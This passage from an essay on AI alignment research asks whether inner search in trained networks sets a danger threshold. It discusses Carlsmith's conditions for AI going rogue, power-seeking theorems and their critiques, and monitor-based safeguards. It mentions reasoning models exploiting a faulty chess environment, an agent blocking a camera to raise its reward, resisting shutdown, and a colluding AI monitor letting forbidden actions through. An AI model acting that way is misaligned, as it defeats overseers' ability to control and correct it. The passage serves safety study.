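Search uses computation that a network might use better in other ways. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, suggests that people expect training to produce search because they are thinking of programs that humans write. Programmers prefer short programs, and search can solve almost any problem with little code. As an extreme example, a program can sort a list by shuffling it until it is in order, which takes very little code but an extremely long time for all but short lists.

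Training a network is a different problem because the network's computation and memory are fixed. In Vendrov's example, the network has 50 consecutive steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the weights that give the best results within those limits, however long their description is. Any computation the network uses to compare options is unavailable for producing a good answer directly.

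Vendrov accepts that search is a continuum and allows for exceptions. Random mazes have few regularities to exploit, so there may be no method that needs less computation than search. A genome has little room for stored responses, which may have led evolution to favor search. Future training methods could have a similar bottleneck. The argument also doesn't apply to systems that steer toward a goal by feedback, as a thermostat does, without comparing options.

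Wentworth objected that efficient searches enumerate very few options. He and Vendrov disagreed partly about what counts as search. Vendrov thinks a person who solves a problem by analogy after considering perhaps a few dozen possibilities is hardly searching, while Wentworth counts any general method of problem-solving as search. The argument that search takes too much computation is strong against searches that evaluate huge numbers of candidates, but much weaker against the efficient kind Wentworth expects.

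Studies of trained networks give mixed support to the argument that networks won't search on highly regular tasks because search takes too much computation. Sokoban levels may be irregular enough to be an exception, so it isn't surprising that networks trained on them search. But chess has plenty of regularities, and Leela's network still looks ahead with only 15 layers. This may be because it learned to imitate a tree search, and Vendrov was unsure what to expect of networks trained that way. A strong chess network that never had a search to imitate would be a better test. If it also looked ahead, that would be evidence against the argument.

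Shah makes a similar point with numbers. A model with 10^15 operations available can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then the quality of the result depends mostly on generating good candidates. Choosing the best of a million plans supplies about 20 bits of selection, so if only one plan in 2^100 is good enough, the process that proposes candidates has to supply the other 80 bits. Another participant in that discussion agreed, but pointed out that choosing among many plans can still improve the result by a few standard deviations. The earlier bell-curve model supports this, even for a mediocre evaluator.

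OpenAI later released its o-series of reasoning models, which can give better answers when they compute for longer. One commentator found Shah's position ironic in retrospect, because AI researchers were now enthusiastic about the kind of inefficient search he had expected training to avoid. Shah stood by his position. He had expected for years that the first powerful systems would be expensive to run. He also saw a great difference between a model that benefits from thinking longer and one with an explicit internal goal that somebody could replace. He seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would have such a goal, but was uncertain about superintelligent ones.

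Reasoning models weaken the argument from a fixed budget, because they can write more when a problem is harder. They are less relevant to hidden search, and the four-in-a-row experiments suggest that extra reasoning can help without deep lookahead. A reasoning model is also easy to redirect by changing its prompt or the evaluator that scores its attempts. Shah responded that if this still worked for superintelligent systems, alignment would turn out not to have been a problem.

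### Conditions besides strong search

Even a strong, general-purpose search might do no harm. In an essay from a later series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith asks what it would take for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that its developers didn't intend. He sets out conditions on the system's agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions require that a system can search over plans and that this search controls what the system does. A language model can write a good business plan without choosing its words by predicting their consequences. In Leela's network, the last layers sometimes discard a solution that earlier layers found. The system must also stick to its plans long enough to carry them out, and its search must include a plan for going rogue.

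An AI system's search for plans may never reach the harmful options. An honest employee may never think of embezzling money, and would reject the idea if it came up. A sociopath may never think of robbing an elderly neighbor, but would do it if the idea occurred to him. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on AI systems that miss harmful options the way the sociopath does, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards.

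A broader search can make a system more likely to generate a harmful plan. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans a system generates is harmful. If it considers 100 plans, it has a 1% chance of generating at least one harmful plan, and if it considers 10,000, the chance is 63%. But if its method of generating plans never produces harmful ones, a broader search won't produce any either. Where researchers can read the plans a system considers, they could check whether the number of harmful ones stays at zero as the search broadens.

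The motivation conditions are that the system has goals about outcomes in the world, and that these goals cover a period long enough to gain power and use it. A model that has to finish a coding task within ten minutes may not have time to hack into more computers, even if doing so would help.

The incentive condition is that the system rates going rogue above its best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company but would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how happy she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how likely she is to succeed.

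Some invented numbers show how these combine. Let her present life be worth 50, a successful theft 100 and getting caught −100, and subtract 20 in either case because she has to lie and steal. If she succeeds with probability *p*, the attempt is worth

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) − 20 = 200*p* − 120.

The attempt is worth more than 50 only if *p* is above 0.85. At even odds, which Carlsmith assumes, it is worth −20 and she stays in her job. If she liked her job enough that her present life were worth 75, she would need a 97.5% chance of success.

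A stronger search can raise *p* by finding better plans. In this example, raising *p* from 0.84 to 0.86 changes her decision. The value at which it changes depends on her motives and circumstances, so two systems with identical search could make opposite choices.

The incentives are simpler for a system that can easily take over the world in many ways. It has little reason to fear failure, and if its scruples rule out one method, it can probably find another. It then needs only a slight preference for power. Carlsmith expects AI developers to meet the agency and motivation conditions by default, because they want systems that can plan and pursue real-world goals. He is much less sure about the incentive condition.

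An experiment could separate the effects of search strength and motivation by giving agents a task they could cheat on. Some agents would get a stronger search with the same objective and horizon, and others would get a different objective or horizon with the same search. If only the changes in motivation affected how often they cheated, search strength would be the wrong variable for a danger threshold on that task.

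### Power-seeking by weak searchers

Mathematical results on power-seeking give another reason to doubt that danger requires strong search. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy under most reward functions tends to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that agents don't have to be optimal to have this tendency, as long as changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect their choices.

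They count the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among outcomes. Suppose an agent can take one of five first actions and always picks the one with the highest reward. For every reward function that favors a particular action, swapping that action's reward with each of the other four gives four reward functions that favor a different action. At least four times as many rearrangements therefore favor one of the other four actions as favor that particular action.

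In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and in four of them the player must stay alive to get the highest value. A player who seeks the lowest value must also stay alive in four of the six.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency also holds for best-of-*n*, with any number of candidates. With one candidate, the choice is random, and Pac-Man dies one time in three whatever the values are. With two, the probability of death is 5/9 if death has the highest value, 3/9 if it has the middle value and 1/9 if it has the lowest. The average is still one in three, as it would be with a thousand candidates. More search makes the choice follow the values more closely but doesn't change this average, which depends only on the share of outcomes that are fatal.

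Ability matters more when an agent has to learn how to reach its options. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions over final screens favor leaving. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the room, whatever the reward. Go-Explore explores much better, so changing the reward can probably redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that agents in the real world will also need a certain level of competence before they tend to seek power. That would be a threshold for reaching options, and an agent might cross it without being good at comparing them.

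Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the 2021 theorem and thinks many of the same criticisms apply to later theorems. He argues that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law.

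He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If that is true, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, and the number of states would be a poor guide to its behavior.

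Thorstad's final objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us what real agents are likely to value. Someone who values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have ended up with those values reversed, because people don't acquire values at random.

This objection seems the most serious, and it applies just as much to Turner and Tadepalli, who also count rearrangements. The theorems suggest what to expect of an agent whose goals are unknown, but developers choose training rewards deliberately. However, Thorstad has only limited evidence that training will give powerful systems acceptable values. He reports that GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, but a model may not do what it says it would. The reasoning models that exploited a faulty chess environment could presumably have explained why that was cheating.

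Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. Suppose one position lets an agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first position. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

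Having more options isn't enough. In one of his examples, going up leads to three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent prefers going down only if it values the second outcome more than the first, which happens half the time with random goals.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the theorem often makes no prediction. Tarsney argues that the theorem is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This fits Carlsmith's view that the incentives become simpler when takeover is easy.

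Training many agents on rewards that developers might actually use would help settle the dispute. If most of them resisted shutdown, counting goals would have given the right answer despite Thorstad's objection. Adding a Dreamland to their environment would show whether the number of available states affects their behavior.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

People disagree partly because they mean different things by a threshold. A *fixed* threshold would be a level of search strength above which any system is dangerous. The gradualists make a convincing case against this. No single scale measures search strength across all tasks, and even when strength is measured in bits, the point where harm begins can differ greatly between two proxies that look equally good in ordinary tests. To make a fixed threshold plausible, researchers would have to find that harm begins at about the same measured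 strength in many unrelated tasks.

A threshold *relative to the task* is the strength a system needs to find and carry out a particular harmful plan. These thresholds clearly exist. In the MONA experiments, an agent began to block the camera once its horizon was long enough for this to increase its reward. Developers can compare the number of steps in a known exploit with the length of plan that the system completes reliably. At 99% reliability per step, an exploit with ten steps works 90% of the time, and one with 500 steps works less than 1% of the time. Developers can't do this for exploits they haven't thought of.

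A threshold *relative to evaluator error* is the point where searching harder starts to make the actual results worse. Gao and colleagues located such points, where actual performance peaks, by checking samples of results. The threshold moves when the evaluator improves, and for some kinds of error it doesn't exist. Crossing it may only undo the gains from weaker search.

A threshold *relative to safeguards* depends on what people do to restrict the system. Carlsmith says a "vulnerability condition" begins when AI systems would have a real chance of succeeding at rogue behavior if nobody actively tried to prevent it. From then on, safety depends on the safeguards, the systems' motives, or both. The condition is local if, for example, a model could do no more than protect its values from retraining, and global if failure could lead to humanity permanently losing control.

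Suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each forbidden action, independently of the others. A plan that needs three such actions succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A stronger search might find a plan that needs only one, which succeeds once in ten. But if the monitor is another AI system and it cooperates with the first, it catches nothing, and the original three-action plan works every time. A system can therefore cross the danger threshold because its safeguards have weakened, without any change in its search.

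Gradualists can accept a threshold of this kind, since a system that improves smoothly may still reach it. Carlsmith thinks AI development is probably heading toward a global vulnerability condition, even if no single system could take over alone. Restraining superintelligent systems would probably require a lot of work by other powerful AI systems, which might also go rogue. To locate the threshold, developers would have to test the AI system against its actual safeguards in a contained setting, measure how often it gets past them, and repeat the test whenever the system or the safeguards change.
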